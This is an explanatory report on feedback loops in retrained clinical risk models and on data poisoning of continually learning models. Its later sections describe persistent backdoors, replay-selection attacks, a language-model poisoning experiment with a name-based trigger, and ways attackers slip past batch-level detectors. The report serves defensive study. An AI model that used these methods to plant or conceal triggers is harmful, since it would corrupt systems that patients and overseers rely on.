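In the corridor with an alert, the recorded rate is 9%, so the alert stays on. In the other, the recorded rate is 5%, so no alert appears. Either corridor could have ended up with the alert, depending on a few early reports. More evenings of data would only make the tablet's wrong answer look more certain, as in the urn with equal districts. This ignores incidents that the extra checks prevent, which would lower the recorded rate in the corridor with the alert.

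The loop should be weakest for serious falls, which staff are likely to learn about with or without an alert. It should be strongest for near misses and mild aggression, which someone may record only after going to look. To separate discovered incidents from reported ones, the form could include a question about whether the reporter found the incident while responding to an alert, and the tablet could log which alerts were on at the time.

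They would not be enough for Ensign and colleagues' correction, because the tablet's alert is a fixed rule with no element of chance. The home could add some chance by randomly picking one in ten of the evenings without an alert and checking the corridor just as carefully. Each incident staff found in these checks would count as ten. But 200 evenings without an alert would give only 20 checks, and at these rates staff would record about two incidents, too few to show whether incidents in the quiet corridor were actually rare.

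## Hospital risk models retrained on patients they have affected

A hospital warning can keep an event out of the records by preventing it, whereas a patrol can add crimes to the police records by finding them. The care-home tablet's warning had the same effect as a hospital warning when an extra carer halved the incidents. After a warning prevents an event, the hospital correctly records that nothing bad happened to the patient. An audit or a second reporter would find no error in that entry, but it can still mislead a model that retrains on it.

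### One hundred flagged patients

Suppose a model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would deteriorate without extra care. Staff act on the warnings, and treatment prevents half of those cases. The records now show 100 high-risk patients, 20 of whom deteriorated. A model retrained on those records alone estimates the risk for such patients at 20%. If the hospital issues warnings only for risks above 25%, the warnings stop, and 40 of the next 100 such patients deteriorate.

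The 20% figure is an accurate forecast for patients who are treated after a warning. But staff need to know what share of patients would deteriorate without the warning and treatment, and that is still 40%.

Keeping older records slows the fall but does not prevent it. In this table, the model retrains after each batch of 100 high-risk patients, using all records collected so far.

| Batch | Warnings | Deteriorated | All records so far | New estimate |
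|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Off | 40 | 40 in 100 | 40% |
| 1 | On | 20 | 60 in 200 | 30% |
| 2 | On | 20 | 80 in 300 | 27% |
| 3 | On | 20 | 100 in 400 | 25% |
| 4 | Off | 40 | 140 in 500 | 28% |

The warnings return after batch 4, but only because 20 more patients deteriorated than would have done so with warnings.

A validation gate that used recent records would favour the wrong model. In batch 1, the original model predicts a risk of 40% but the recorded rate is 20%, so a model retrained to predict 20% looks more accurate.

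### Simulated intensive-care units

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated this problem with the records of 130,000 intensive-care patients in Boston and New York in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022; published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in 2023). To imitate successful warnings, they changed the recorded outcomes of some of the patients a model had correctly flagged from bad to good. They call the share they changed the effective intervention rate. It is 50% in the example above, and the lowest nonzero rate they simulated was 5%.

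They set each model to catch 90% of bad outcomes, so a worse model raised more false alarms. They measured false alarms using specificity, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model does not flag.

In the first scenario, the team divided the Boston records into ten periods and, after each period, retrained a model that predicts death. The second scenario began with a model that predicts kidney injury, which can lead to death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 were linked to a kidney injury, so preventing injuries changed the records the team then used to train a new model to predict death. In the third, both models ran at once, and treating a patient because of one model's warning could make the other's prediction out of date.

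| Scenario | Measure | Models with no effect on care | Models that affect care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death model retrained once, 5% of flagged cases prevented | Specificity | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| New death model after a kidney model, 5% prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| New death model after a kidney model, 50% prevented | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Both models at once, staff act on 75% of warnings | Kidney predictions still valid and correct | 0.45 | 0.33 |
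| Both models at once, staff act on 75% of warnings | Death predictions still valid and correct | 0.49 | 0.35 |

The first row means that among 100 patients who would survive, false alarms rose from 56 to 73. According to HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023), specificity in the journal version fell by 9% to 39% in the first scenario and by 8% to 15% in the second. In the third, each model reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

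Preventing 5% of flagged deaths may not explain all of the damage, since it seems too small a change. Vaid and colleagues also assumed in their simulation that staff would neglect some unflagged patients, so they changed the outcomes of 1% of unflagged patients from good to bad. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and preventing 5% of those deaths removes four or five from the records. With a specificity of 0.44, the model leaves 396 of the 900 survivors unflagged, and neglect adds about four deaths among them. Neglect therefore changes nearly as many labels as successful treatment does. The added deaths are among patients who look healthy, so a model that must catch 90% of deaths has to flag many more people. Vaid and colleagues state that retraining can impair a model even with little or no neglect, but their main figures include neglect.

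### Predictions that come true because staff act on them

Some predictions cause the outcome they forecast, and others prevent it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) contrasts a prediction of death that leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment with a readmission warning, which prompts care that keeps the patient out of hospital.

Adam, Chang and colleagues simulated the second kind in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (2020), using 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Whenever the model wrongly predicted that a patient would die and the simulated doctor trusted it, the software recorded a death. Later versions of the model trained on these false confirmations.

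A model updated every year did much better than one trained once on the earliest two years when this loop was absent, but worse when it was present. In one test with the loop, the share of survivors wrongly predicted to die started at 20% and rose with each update. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, hardly changed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome gets a higher score than one who does not, so it depends only on the order of the scores. The loop raised the scores without much changing their order, so a validation gate that checked only AUC would have approved every update.

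The false-alarm rate rose fastest when the model learned only from the newest batch, and more slowly when each update included the original training data. A device with little memory is therefore at a disadvantage, especially if, like the vibration monitor, it discards each reading after learning from it. The rise was also slower when doctors relied more on their own judgement.

### Measuring the effect on a real ward

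Both simulations had to assume how often staff act and how often their actions change the outcome. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, measured this for CHARTwatch, a warning system that a Toronto hospital has used on its medical wards since October 2020. They followed 100 consecutive alerts by surveying clinicians and checking patients' charts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of the alerts and were more likely to act when they agreed.

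The team then simulated retraining at a range of prevention rates. A rate of 10% most closely matched CHARTwatch. The resulting bias changed the model's AUC by less than 2% at any one retraining, but the losses added up over time.

At that rate, 36 of the 100 flagged patients in the invented example would deteriorate instead of 20, and a retrained model would still estimate their risk at 36%. The loss is much smaller than in the Boston simulation, where AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining at half that prevention rate. The two studies used different patients and models, and the Boston figure includes neglect. The Toronto estimate is probably the better guide for an ordinary ward because its prevention rate came from real alerts. But the retraining was simulated, and a more effective warning than CHARTwatch's would damage its own training data more.

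Successful warnings can also lead a hospital to retrain a model that has nothing wrong with it. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated a model whose true accuracy never changed. When its warnings raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, its measured recall was about 40% below its true value, and its measured precision, the share of warnings that are right, was about 65% below. In the example of 100 flagged patients, successful treatment makes precision appear to fall from 40% to 20%.

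For the same reason, stable performance figures do not always mean that a model is helping patients. If the model predicts a 40% risk for each of 100 flagged patients and 40 of them deteriorate, its forecast was accurate but the warnings helped nobody. In 2025, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues showed that a model can keep predicting accurately after deployment while harming patients. They argue that hospitals should judge such models by their effect on treatment and outcomes.

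### New patients, new codes and new tests

Hospitals retrain models because patients and medicine change. *Safe AI for health and beyond* (Abroshan, Burkhart and colleagues, 2023) gives breast cancer as an example. More screening finds smaller tumours, and better treatment helps patients live longer, so a model trained on records from the 1980s may underestimate a new patient's chances of survival. Change can also be sudden. During the first wave of COVID-19, the pattern of sepsis alerts changed so much that one hospital temporarily switched them off, according to I.M. Matters' *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

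*Managing Data Shifts in Clinical AI* describes a study in which models retrained after a detected data shift did better than models left alone, especially during the pandemic. The best version was retrained every 120 days on the latest 60 days of data. More frequent updates risked fitting the model to chance variation or erasing patterns it had learned earlier.

Sometimes a hospital's records change while its patients stay the same. The Boston hospital replaced its record software in 2008, and an earlier study found that models' accuracy dropped sharply that year. Adam and colleagues avoided the drop by matching the old software's codes to the new ones. The earlier study had recommended retraining on only the most recent year, which adapted fastest to the new software, but this was one of the worst ways to update when Adam and colleagues added their feedback loop. A hospital therefore needs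 to know why accuracy has fallen before choosing how to respond.

New equipment or tests can make a model better for some patients and worse for others. *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?* (2026) describes an experiment that added laboratory results to a model that issues alerts for the 20% of patients with the highest scores. Among patients who were later admitted, the model flagged more of those with laboratory results and far fewer of those without. The share flagged among patients without results fell by between 72% and 80% in every racial group. Among those covered by Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, it fell from 6.3% to 0.7%.

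Freezing the original model and adding only a term for laboratory results did not solve the problem. Patients without results stayed in the same order relative to each other, but patients with results moved ahead of them and took the limited places on the alert list. Changing how the list was drawn up worked better than any change to the model. The same displacement could happen in a care home with bed sensors in half its rooms and enough staff to respond to only a few alerts each night.

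### A national score that did not need retraining

Evidence that a deployed model got worse is harder to find than evidence that it was inaccurate. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an evaluation covering 38,455 hospital stays, in which the model's AUC was 0.63, its recall was 33% and 12% of its alerts were correct. One evaluation is not enough to tell whether the model had got worse or had never worked well there.

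Scotland's SPARRA score estimates each resident's risk of an emergency hospital admission in the next year, and family doctors can use it to plan care. The health service calculated the third version every month from 2013 to 2023 without retraining the model. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes the fourth version and tests whether it could also run without retraining. The team trained a model once, on data up to May 2014, and used it to make predictions at five dates between May 2015 and May 2017. Its accuracy did not fall significantly, so retraining over that period was unnecessary.

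The individual scores did go out of date. When the team used people's 2014 scores to predict later admissions, accuracy gradually declined because the people had aged or become ill. Running the old model on up-to-date information fixed this. The care-home tablet could do the same if its model used facts about residents, such as their age and recent falls. The simple version only counts incidents, so it has no such facts to update.

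The 50,000 people whom the fourth version ranked as most at risk included about 4,000 more who were later admitted than the third version's top 50,000. The fourth version also used newer methods, so fresh data may not explain the gain. Its training records came from years when doctors could already see the third version's scores, so some records may show no admission because the scores helped prevent one.

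Retraining has a clearer benefit when a model moves to another hospital. In *Predicting readmission or death after discharge from the ICU*, de Hond, Kant and colleagues (2023) tested an existing model in a new setting. HealthITAnalytics reported in *Retraining Improves Performance of ICU Predictive Analytics Model* that retraining and recalibrating the model there significantly improved its predictions.

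### Recording warnings and estimating untreated risk

A hospital can correct for the effect of its warnings only if it knows which patients the model flagged and what staff did next. Vaid and colleagues recommend recording both, but add that hospitals without a suitable system would have to stop using their models until they had one. If the records show only which patients were flagged, the hospital may have to treat every flagged patient's outcome as unreliable.

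A hospital that knows which patients were affected must still decide what to do with their records. The table combines 100 high-risk patients from before the model, 40 of whom deteriorated, with 100 who received warnings. The true risk without treatment is 40% throughout.

| What the hospital does with the 100 warned patients | Estimate if treatment prevents half the cases | Estimate if it prevents a tenth |
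|---|---|---|
| Keeps them all | 30% | 38% |
| Drops those who did not deteriorate | 50% | 56% |
| Drops them all | 40% | 40% |

Colacci and colleagues tried the approach in the second row and concluded that it may help. In this example, the approach overestimates the risk because it removes many patients who would have been fine anyway. At the prevention rate closest to CHARTwatch's, keeping all patients gives a much better estimate. The approach could still preserve the order of patients' scores, which is what AUC measures.

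In simulations, Adam and colleagues got the best results by dropping every patient the model had flagged from the retraining data. But a hospital that did this would learn almost nothing new about its sickest patients. If their untreated risk rose to 60%, the estimate in the last row would stay at 40%.

Another option is to keep the records and tell the model who received treatment. Ansari and colleagues warn that this can backfire. Staff usually treat the sickest patients, so the model may learn that treatment is a sign of high risk. They propose estimating how many cases the warnings prevented. For precision, their correction amounts to

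true precision = observed precision + cases prevented / warnings issued

If the warnings led staff to treat 100 more patients, and treatment lowers each patient's risk by 20 percentage points, the warnings prevented about 20 cases. The corrected precision is 20% + 20/100, or 40%. If the hospital assumed that treatment lowered the risk by only 10 points, it would calculate 30%.

The result therefore depends on a good estimate of the effect of treatment, and the hospital cannot prove that it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with a single prediction per patient, while a ward may recalculate a patient's risk every hour.

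### Withholding some warnings at random

A hospital could measure untreated risk directly by withholding warnings from a few randomly chosen patients. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) proposes training each update on such a group. These patients may still receive ordinary care, but nobody uses the risk score to guide it.

Withholding warnings will lead to preventable harm for some patients. If the hospital withholds warnings from 10 of the 100 flagged patients, about 4 of the 10 will deteriorate instead of 2. Ten patients are also too few to estimate the risk precisely, since 4 cases in 10 are compatible with a true risk of anywhere from 17% to 69%. Estimating the risk to within about 10 percentage points would require withholding warnings from roughly 90 patients, which would lead to about 18 preventable deteriorations.

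Ansari and colleagues consider the objection especially serious once clinicians rely on the warnings as part of standard care. Adam and colleagues worry that random decisions would cause a practical problem, because clinicians who saw the system treat two similar patients differently might stop trusting it, and expect that hospitals would refuse to use it.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that updating without such a group also harms patients, because everyone then gets biased risk estimates. They argue that in general no alternative does as well, and they give methods for choosing a group size that balances the two harms. They also prove that the total harm can grow in proportion to the two-thirds power of the population. Eight times as many patients would then mean only about four times the total harm, or half as much per patient.

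A hospital has the strongest case for withholding warnings when it introduces a model and does not yet know whether they help. Later, the harm from withholding them depends on how well they work. If they prevented a tenth of cases instead of half, withholding them from 90 flagged patients would lead to about 4 extra deteriorations instead of 18. But the training records would then need little correction, so there would also be little reason to withhold warnings.

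A single care home is too small for this, as it was for random checks of a quiet corridor. Even if the tablet showed a warning on all 40 evenings, withholding it on one in ten would leave only four evenings to learn from.

### Recalibrating instead of retraining

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking of patients and adjusts only how high the predicted risks are. Suppose a model predicts fall risks of 5%, 10% and 20% for three groups of residents. After the home admits frailer people, the true rates are 10%, 20% and 40%. Doubling every prediction corrects all three. The home estimates only this multiplier, using incidents from every group, so recalibration needs far less data than retraining. It would fail if a new drug made only the lowest-risk group more likely to fall, because the order of the groups might then be wrong.

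Recalibration doesn't remove the effect of successful warnings. If the hospital adjusted its predictions to match what happened to the 100 flagged patients, it would lower the predicted risk from 40% to 20%, just as retraining did. Vaid and colleagues recalibrated their model after each retraining, and it still got worse.

The hospital could instead recalibrate using patients who received no warning. If the model affects care only through warnings, it should not have changed these patients' outcomes. If they deteriorated twice as often as predicted, the hospital would double the predictions for everyone. This assumes that the risk has changed by the same factor for high-risk patients, which the hospital cannot check directly without withholding some warnings.

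## Telling poisoned data from real change: experiments and a theorem

The hospital models went wrong on records that no one had falsified. When someone may also be falsifying records, a device has to work out whether a sudden change in its data is real. In the invented example of the care-home tablet, false incidents and honest reports about new residents produced nearly the same estimate. Researchers have studied how much harm poisoned data can do to a model that trains in stages, and when the data alone is enough to detect the poisoning.

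Most of their experiments use collections of small labelled pictures. The researchers split a collection into batches, which they call tasks, and train the model on one batch at a time. In many of these tests, each batch introduces new kinds of object that never come back, so later data cannot correct what the model learned about them. The tablet, by contrast, would receive data on both incidents and quiet shifts every month, and honest reports would keep correcting its estimate. The image results therefore probably overstate how long one bad batch would harm it. But a home with four incidents in 40 shifts has very little honest data to correct the estimate.

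### One bad batch

In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who could alter the pictures in one batch but could not see the model or any other batch. They split CIFAR-10, a collection with ten kinds of object, into five batches of two kinds each. Most tests used CIFAR-100 instead, with 50 kinds in the first batch and ten in each of the next five. They degraded the pictures in one batch with standard effects such as blur and left every label correct. In some versions they degraded only half the kinds of object in the batch, so that the model could tell those from the rest by the blur instead of by what the pictures showed.

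The models did worse on the batches before and after the poisoned one. When the team put the same degraded pictures into a single large training set, accuracy on the other kinds of object did not fall, because the model was learning from clean and degraded pictures at the same time.

Training in batches also makes it easier to poison a large share of the data at once. Many filters look for a few odd examples among many normal ones. An attacker who supplies one small batch can corrupt all of it, leaving no normal examples in that batch for comparison. A care home could have the same problem without an attacker if one agency worker covered every evening for a fortnight and wrote every entry.

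The team's defence is to save the model before each batch, train on the batch, test for poison and restore the saved copy if the test is positive. The test measures how much the responses in each layer of the network change during training, and compares this with the change produced by one early batch that they assume is clean. They evaluated it on batches of which 92% were clean and 8% poisoned. With so few poisoned batches, a test that caught all 8 in every 100 but also flagged a tenth of the 92 clean ones would reject more clean batches than poisoned ones.

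All the clean batches in that evaluation came from CIFAR-100. In a care home, clean data from the first month after an influx of frailer residents might also change the model more than the early reference batch did, and the test would then reject that data.

False labels can also make a model forget old cases while its performance on others seems unaffected. In *PACOL* (2023), Liu and Ditzler describe an attacker who takes examples from an old batch, mislabels them and adds them to a later batch. A small number, such as 1% of the batch, can be enough. They found that this mislabelling did much more damage in continual learning than in ordinary training. They also built a version that keeps the labels unchanged and slightly alters the current pictures, so that training on them changes the model's weights in nearly the same direction as the mislabelled examples would. These altered pictures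 were harder to filter out.

The nearest equivalent on the tablet is a backdated entry, which changes the record of a month no one looks at any more. But the original tablet only counts incidents, so it isn't subject to this kind of forgetting. Adding one false incident to a record of 100 shifts with 10 real incidents moves the rate from 10% to 10.9%. The risk shown in the image results is more relevant to a tablet that runs a neural network.

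### Choosing what the model rehearses

An attacker can also use replay to harm a model without adding false records. Sharshar, Kummari and Guizani (2026), in *Amnesia*, studied an insider who can choose which stored examples the model replays but cannot change the examples, the labels or the model. In the study, software checks that the number of replayed examples stays the same and that their mix of labels stays close to the buffer's. Within those limits, the attacker favours examples that should cause the most forgetting.

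The team tested it on four image collections with a buffer of 500 examples and averaged the results over five runs. These are the results for ordinary replay. The first version of the attack spreads its changes over many labels, and the second concentrates them on a few.

| Image collection | Accuracy without attack | Spread-out attack | Concentrated attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50.4% | 29.3% | 25.1% |
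| CORe50 | 55.4% | 32.5% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.2% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17.0% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

The concentrated attack often did more harm, but it also exceeded the team's stricter warning levels more often. In 95% of its updates, the spread-out attack on CIFAR-10 used no more than about 5% of the permitted deviation. With ten equally common labels and 50 replayed examples, moving one example from one label to another causes roughly that much deviation. Much of the damage may therefore have come from the choice of examples within each label, which a check on label totals cannot detect.

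A tablet that replayed only some of its log would have the same weakness. Someone could make it replay incidents from one corridor and neglect those from another, and the total number of incidents would look normal. But a table of 40 shifts, or even 4,000, is small enough for the device to train on all of it every time. If it does, an insider has no selection to manipulate.

### Backdoors that fade and backdoors that last

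Continual learning can erase a backdoor. Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three existing kinds of backdoor in the first of five image batches. All three worked at first but failed after the model had learned two or three more batches. As the weights changed, the network stopped responding to the trigger and went back to relying on features such as a dog's face.

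They then designed two attacks that survive later training, but both require much more access than the ability to add records. In one, the attacker tampers with the training code. In the other, the attacker controls how the model trains on a single batch and stores the trigger in the parts of the network that matter most for that batch, because later training tends to change those parts little. In one measurement, the weights in those parts changed by 0.05 on average over the following batches, compared with 0.36 for randomly chosen parts.

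Guo and colleagues tested the second attack with six continual-learning methods, two networks and three image benchmarks. The trigger worked more than 90% of the time in most combinations, and never less than 82%. A supplier of the tablet's software or starting model could carry out this attack, as could anyone who tampered with either before the home installed it, but a carer typing false reports could not.

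A home also can't count on an ordinary backdoor to fade. Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks*, point out that every common remedy for forgetting can preserve a backdoor. Penalties on changing important weights protect any malicious behaviour stored in those weights, replay trains the model on the poisoned examples again, and frozen parts of a network keep whatever they learned. On a tablet that retrains on its whole log, a backdoor would last as long as the false entries stayed in the log.

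Their own defence includes a filter that sorts the examples under each label into two groups. Examples with the same trigger tend to resemble one another, so the filter usually treats the tighter group as suspicious. It skips any label with fewer than ten examples, because grouping so few would be unreliable. The tablet's four incidents would all pass unchecked. With more data, the filter might flag honest reports, because six falls caused by the same loose handrail would also form a tight group.

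Alfous and Kuniyilh (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks on Contrastive Continual Learning for IoT Systems*, apply similar reasoning to connected sensors. The networks they consider learn by placing similar readings close together and different ones far apart. A trigger could be an ordinary operating condition, such as night-time running or a heavy load, and the device might treat the poisoned readings as natural drift. They also argue that the small replay buffers on such devices give each poisoned example more influence. Both suggestions are plausible, and the vibration monitor that learned a false state shows that the first could happen. But the paper reports no experiments and contains a stray line of prompt text, so it is weak evidence for how often such attacks would succeed.

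### When clean data makes poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, November 2026) showed that honest records can strengthen the effect of false ones instead of diluting it.

One of their experiments used a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They took 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, added a white patch in one corner and labelled them all "7". They also included 2,000 correctly labelled pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. Then they tested whether adding the patch to a 5, 6, 8 or 9 would make the network mistake it for a 7.

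| Clean pictures added | Patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s classified as 7 |
|---|---|
| None | 9.8% |
| 9,000 pictures of 0 to 4, without the patch | 60.5% |
| 9,000 more pictures of 5, 6, 8 and 9, without the patch | 6.2% |

Without the extra pictures, every 0 to 4 in the additional training had both a patch and the label "7", so either the patch or the shape of the digit could explain the label. The clean pictures of 0 to 4 ruled out the shape, which left the patch. More pictures of the other digits ruled out neither explanation.

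The same thing happened with language models. The team told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model, trained on those lists, never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and still answered everyone else in English. Training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps did not have this effect.

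They offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation:

share of the behaviour learned = 1 / (1 + s/P + s/(k + q × N))

P is the number of poisoned examples and N the number of clean ones. The similarity *q* runs from 0, for unrelated clean data, to 1, for clean data from the same kind of task without the trigger. The constants *k* and *s* describe how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task (*k*) and to the trigger (*s*). With the team's illustrative values of *k* = 50 and *s* = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives a share of 3% with no clean data and 76% with 100,000 closely matching clean examples. If the clean data are unrelated, the share stays at 3% however many clean examples there are.

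The image and language experiments used far more data than a care home has, and the effect needed a minimum amount of poison, about 500 examples in one version of the German test. But the explanation doesn't depend on pictures or words. Suppose someone files false quiet entries for room 12, all at night, and the log has no other night entries. The model might learn that nights are quiet. Then honest night reports arrive from other rooms, including some incidents, and room 12 is left as the explanation for the quiet entries. A test of the false entries on their own would have found little wrong with what the model learned from them about room 12. Clarke and colleagues likewise conclude, about checks on training data, that whether a batch is harmless can depend on the rest of the training set.

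### Which attacks a cautious model can survive

These experiments each show what one attack did to one kind of model. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, ask which attacks a defender could withstand in principle. They consider models that balance each new batch against the previous version:

new model = the model that minimises [average error on the new batch + ½ × H × (distance from the previous model)²]

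A large H makes the model cautious, and an infinite H makes it ignore the batch. In a model with many weights, H is a matrix and can hold some of them more tightly than others. For a model that consists of a single rate, like the tablet's, the rule comes down to a weighted average:

new estimate = keep × previous estimate + (1 − keep) × rate in the new batch

where keep = H / (1 + H). If H is 3, the tablet keeps three quarters of its old estimate. An old estimate of 10% and a new batch at 18% then give 12%. If H equals the number of earlier batches, the rule gives the plain average of all batches.

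Hu and Duan classify attacks by frequency, size and direction. An attack is frequent if the number of poisoned batches grows in proportion to the total, and infrequent if it stops at a fixed number. It is unbounded if the permitted size of each change grows at least as fast as the number of batches, and bounded if it grows more slowly. It is shifted if the changes push in a consistent direction, and non-shifted if they average out to zero. For each combination, Hu and Duan ask whether the model's error is certain to shrink towards zero as batches accumulate.

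| Frequency | Size | Direction | Can the defender guarantee that the error disappears? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | Bounded | Shifted | No general guarantee |
| Frequent | Unbounded | Either | No general guarantee |
| Infrequent | Unbounded | Either | Yes, by detecting and rejecting suspicious batches |
| Frequent | Bounded | Non-shifted | Yes, by learning less where noise does most harm |

The proof of the first row needs only a single rate. Suppose an attacker adds the same amount, D, to every batch. Ignoring random variation, the error in the estimate follows

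new error − D = keep × (old error − D)

so the gap between the error and D shrinks with each batch. If the true rate is 10%, D is 8 points and the tablet keeps three quarters of its estimate each time, then ten batches take it from 10% to about 17.5%, on the way to 18%. The designer can make the model more cautious, which slows this down. But a model cautious enough never to reach 18% would also never fully correct a wrong starting estimate, even if nobody attacked it.

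An attacker can poison only some of the batches. In this example, the true rate is still 10%, the tablet takes the plain average of all batches, and each poisoned batch is 8 percentage points too high.

| Batches so far | Estimate if a quarter of all batches are poisoned | Estimate if only three batches are ever poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 11.2% |
| 100 | 12% | 10.24% |
| 300 | 12% | 10.08% |

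The 2-point error is permanent if a quarter of all batches are poisoned, but if only three batches are, it falls to 0.08 points after 300 batches. A tablet that retrained weekly would need almost six years to process that many. Giving recent batches more weight would clear old poison sooner, but it would also let each new poisoned batch move the estimate further.

If the attacker instead raised some batches by 8 points and lowered others by 8 at random, the changes would largely cancel out. The typical error would be about 0.8 points after 100 batches and 0.4 after 400. Random noise could stop the average from settling only if it kept growing, which it can't do here because a rate must stay between 0% and 100%. For a tablet that gives each batch equal weight, the dangerous case is therefore a frequent push in one direction, such as under-reporting, even though nobody intends that as an attack.

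### One log, two explanations

Using the median instead would not fully solve the problem. If a quarter of the batches are at 18% and the rest at 10%, the median is 10%, which is correct only if the high batches are false.

But suppose those batches are the winter months. In one home, the true rate is 10% all year and someone adds false incidents every winter. In another, the true rate rises to 18% in winter and every report is accurate. The two homes can have identical logs. Any calculation that uses only the log will give the same answer for both, so it must be wrong about one of them. The median would miss the real winter increase in the second home, while a model that learned the seasonal pattern would overestimate the winter rate in the first.

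Hu and Duan write that frequent, shifted poison can be statistically indistinguishable from legitimate change. A defence that filters out one will also filter out the other.

Their theorem proves that for some problems, no method of the kind they study can guarantee success. It doesn't prove that every poisoning attack will succeed, and it leaves open whether other kinds of method could do better. A clumsy attacker may leave obvious traces, such as 30 incidents entered in the same minute. But the example of the two homes doesn't depend on their update rule, so a more sophisticated model would face the same problem if the logs were identical.

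### Comparing consecutive updates

For infrequent attacks, Hu and Duan propose task-to-task verification. An unusually large change in the model is not enough to identify a poisoned batch, because an honest batch can cause an equally large change by correcting earlier damage. Suppose the tablet keeps three quarters of its estimate and the true rate is 10%. A poisoned batch at 16% moves a correct estimate up by 1.5 points. If earlier poison has already raised the estimate to 16%, an honest batch at 10% moves it down by 1.5 points.

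Task-to-task verification combines the last two changes to cancel out the effect of the older model. For a single rate, the score is the difference between the rates in the two latest batches. Two unpoisoned batches at 10% give a score of zero, even if the model they are correcting is badly wrong. In a larger model, the score compares the two batches only on the features they share.

If the score is much higher than its recent average, the system discards both of the latest updates, because the score doesn't show which batch was poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the cut-off was 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores. The method needs to store only the last few versions of the model and some information about their training, so it would suit a small device.

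Hu and Duan prove that, for linear models and a fixed number of poisoned batches, this defence lets the error shrink to zero as the total number of batches grows. Their bound on the squared error grows with the square of the number of poisoned batches and is inversely proportional to the total number of batches. If the number of poisoned batches doubles, the same guarantee therefore requires four times as many batches in total.

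The experiments tested the method on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, each split into 100 batches of 500 images, with ten batches poisoned at random. The method detected all ten in both tests. On CIFAR-100, where training changed only the last layer of an existing network, accuracy stayed close to that of an unattacked model. Accuracy alone would have been a poor way to detect poisoning, because it looked stable there during the attack while the detection scores jumped.

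A replay-based method held up better against the ten poisoned batches than a standard method that only limits changes to important weights, because its clean stored examples kept it from drifting too far. But replay was a disadvantage when the attacker could add noise to every batch, and the replay-based method did much worse. The defence in the last row of the table, which learns less from the features most vulnerable to noise, lost less accuracy than either method.

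The detection results give little evidence of how the detector would handle real change, because the tests contained none. Hu and Duan shuffled each collection before splitting it into batches, so every clean batch was a random sample from the same mix of pictures. The poison on CIFAR-100 was also crude, a large constant added to every input number. A detector that can separate a huge shift from no shift might still confuse a moderate attack with a real change, such as the arrival of new residents.

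This example applies the published procedure to the tablet, with invented rates and the cut-off from the CIFAR-10 test.

| Batch | Reported rate | Difference from the previous batch | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 10%, 11%, 9%, 10%, 11%, 10% | 1.2 points on average | Accepted |
| 7 | 18% | 8 points | Batches 6 and 7 discarded |
| 8 | 18% | No comparison, because the system has just gone back | Accepted |
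| 9 | 18% | 0 points | Accepted |

If batch 7 was a single attack and the rate then returned to 10%, the procedure has worked but lost one honest batch. If new residents arrived in batch 7, it has lost two honest batches and then adapted. If someone started filing false incidents in batch 7 and kept doing so, it has adapted to those too. An attacker could avoid even the first rejection by raising the rate one percentage point at a time.

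Small batches would make detection even harder. If each batch covered 40 shifts and the true rate stayed at 10%, the rates in two consecutive batches would typically differ by 6 or 7 points by chance, so an 8-point jump would hardly stand out. The 500 pictures in each CIFAR batch gave the detector a much steadier baseline than a care home could provide.

### Evidence from outside the log

The two homes have identical logs, but different events took place in them, and those events leave other evidence. A list of admissions could show whether frailer residents arrived before the rate rose. Provenance records could show that all the extra incidents were entered from one login. Neither would be conclusive, since a new night carer may simply report more diligently, but both give a reviewer something to investigate that the rates do not.

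An audit can be more decisive and may not need to be large. Suppose the winter log shows an 18% incident rate but the true rate is 10%, because someone has relabelled quiet shifts as incidents. Then 8 of every 18 logged incidents are false. If a manager picks five logged incidents at random and can establish whether each one happened, the manager has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false report.

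Hidden incidents are much harder to find this way. If the true rate is 18% and the log shows 10%, only about 9% of the shifts logged as quiet had an incident. The manager would have to investigate about 33 quiet shifts for the same chance of finding a hidden incident.

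## Checks on entries, batches and models before an update goes live

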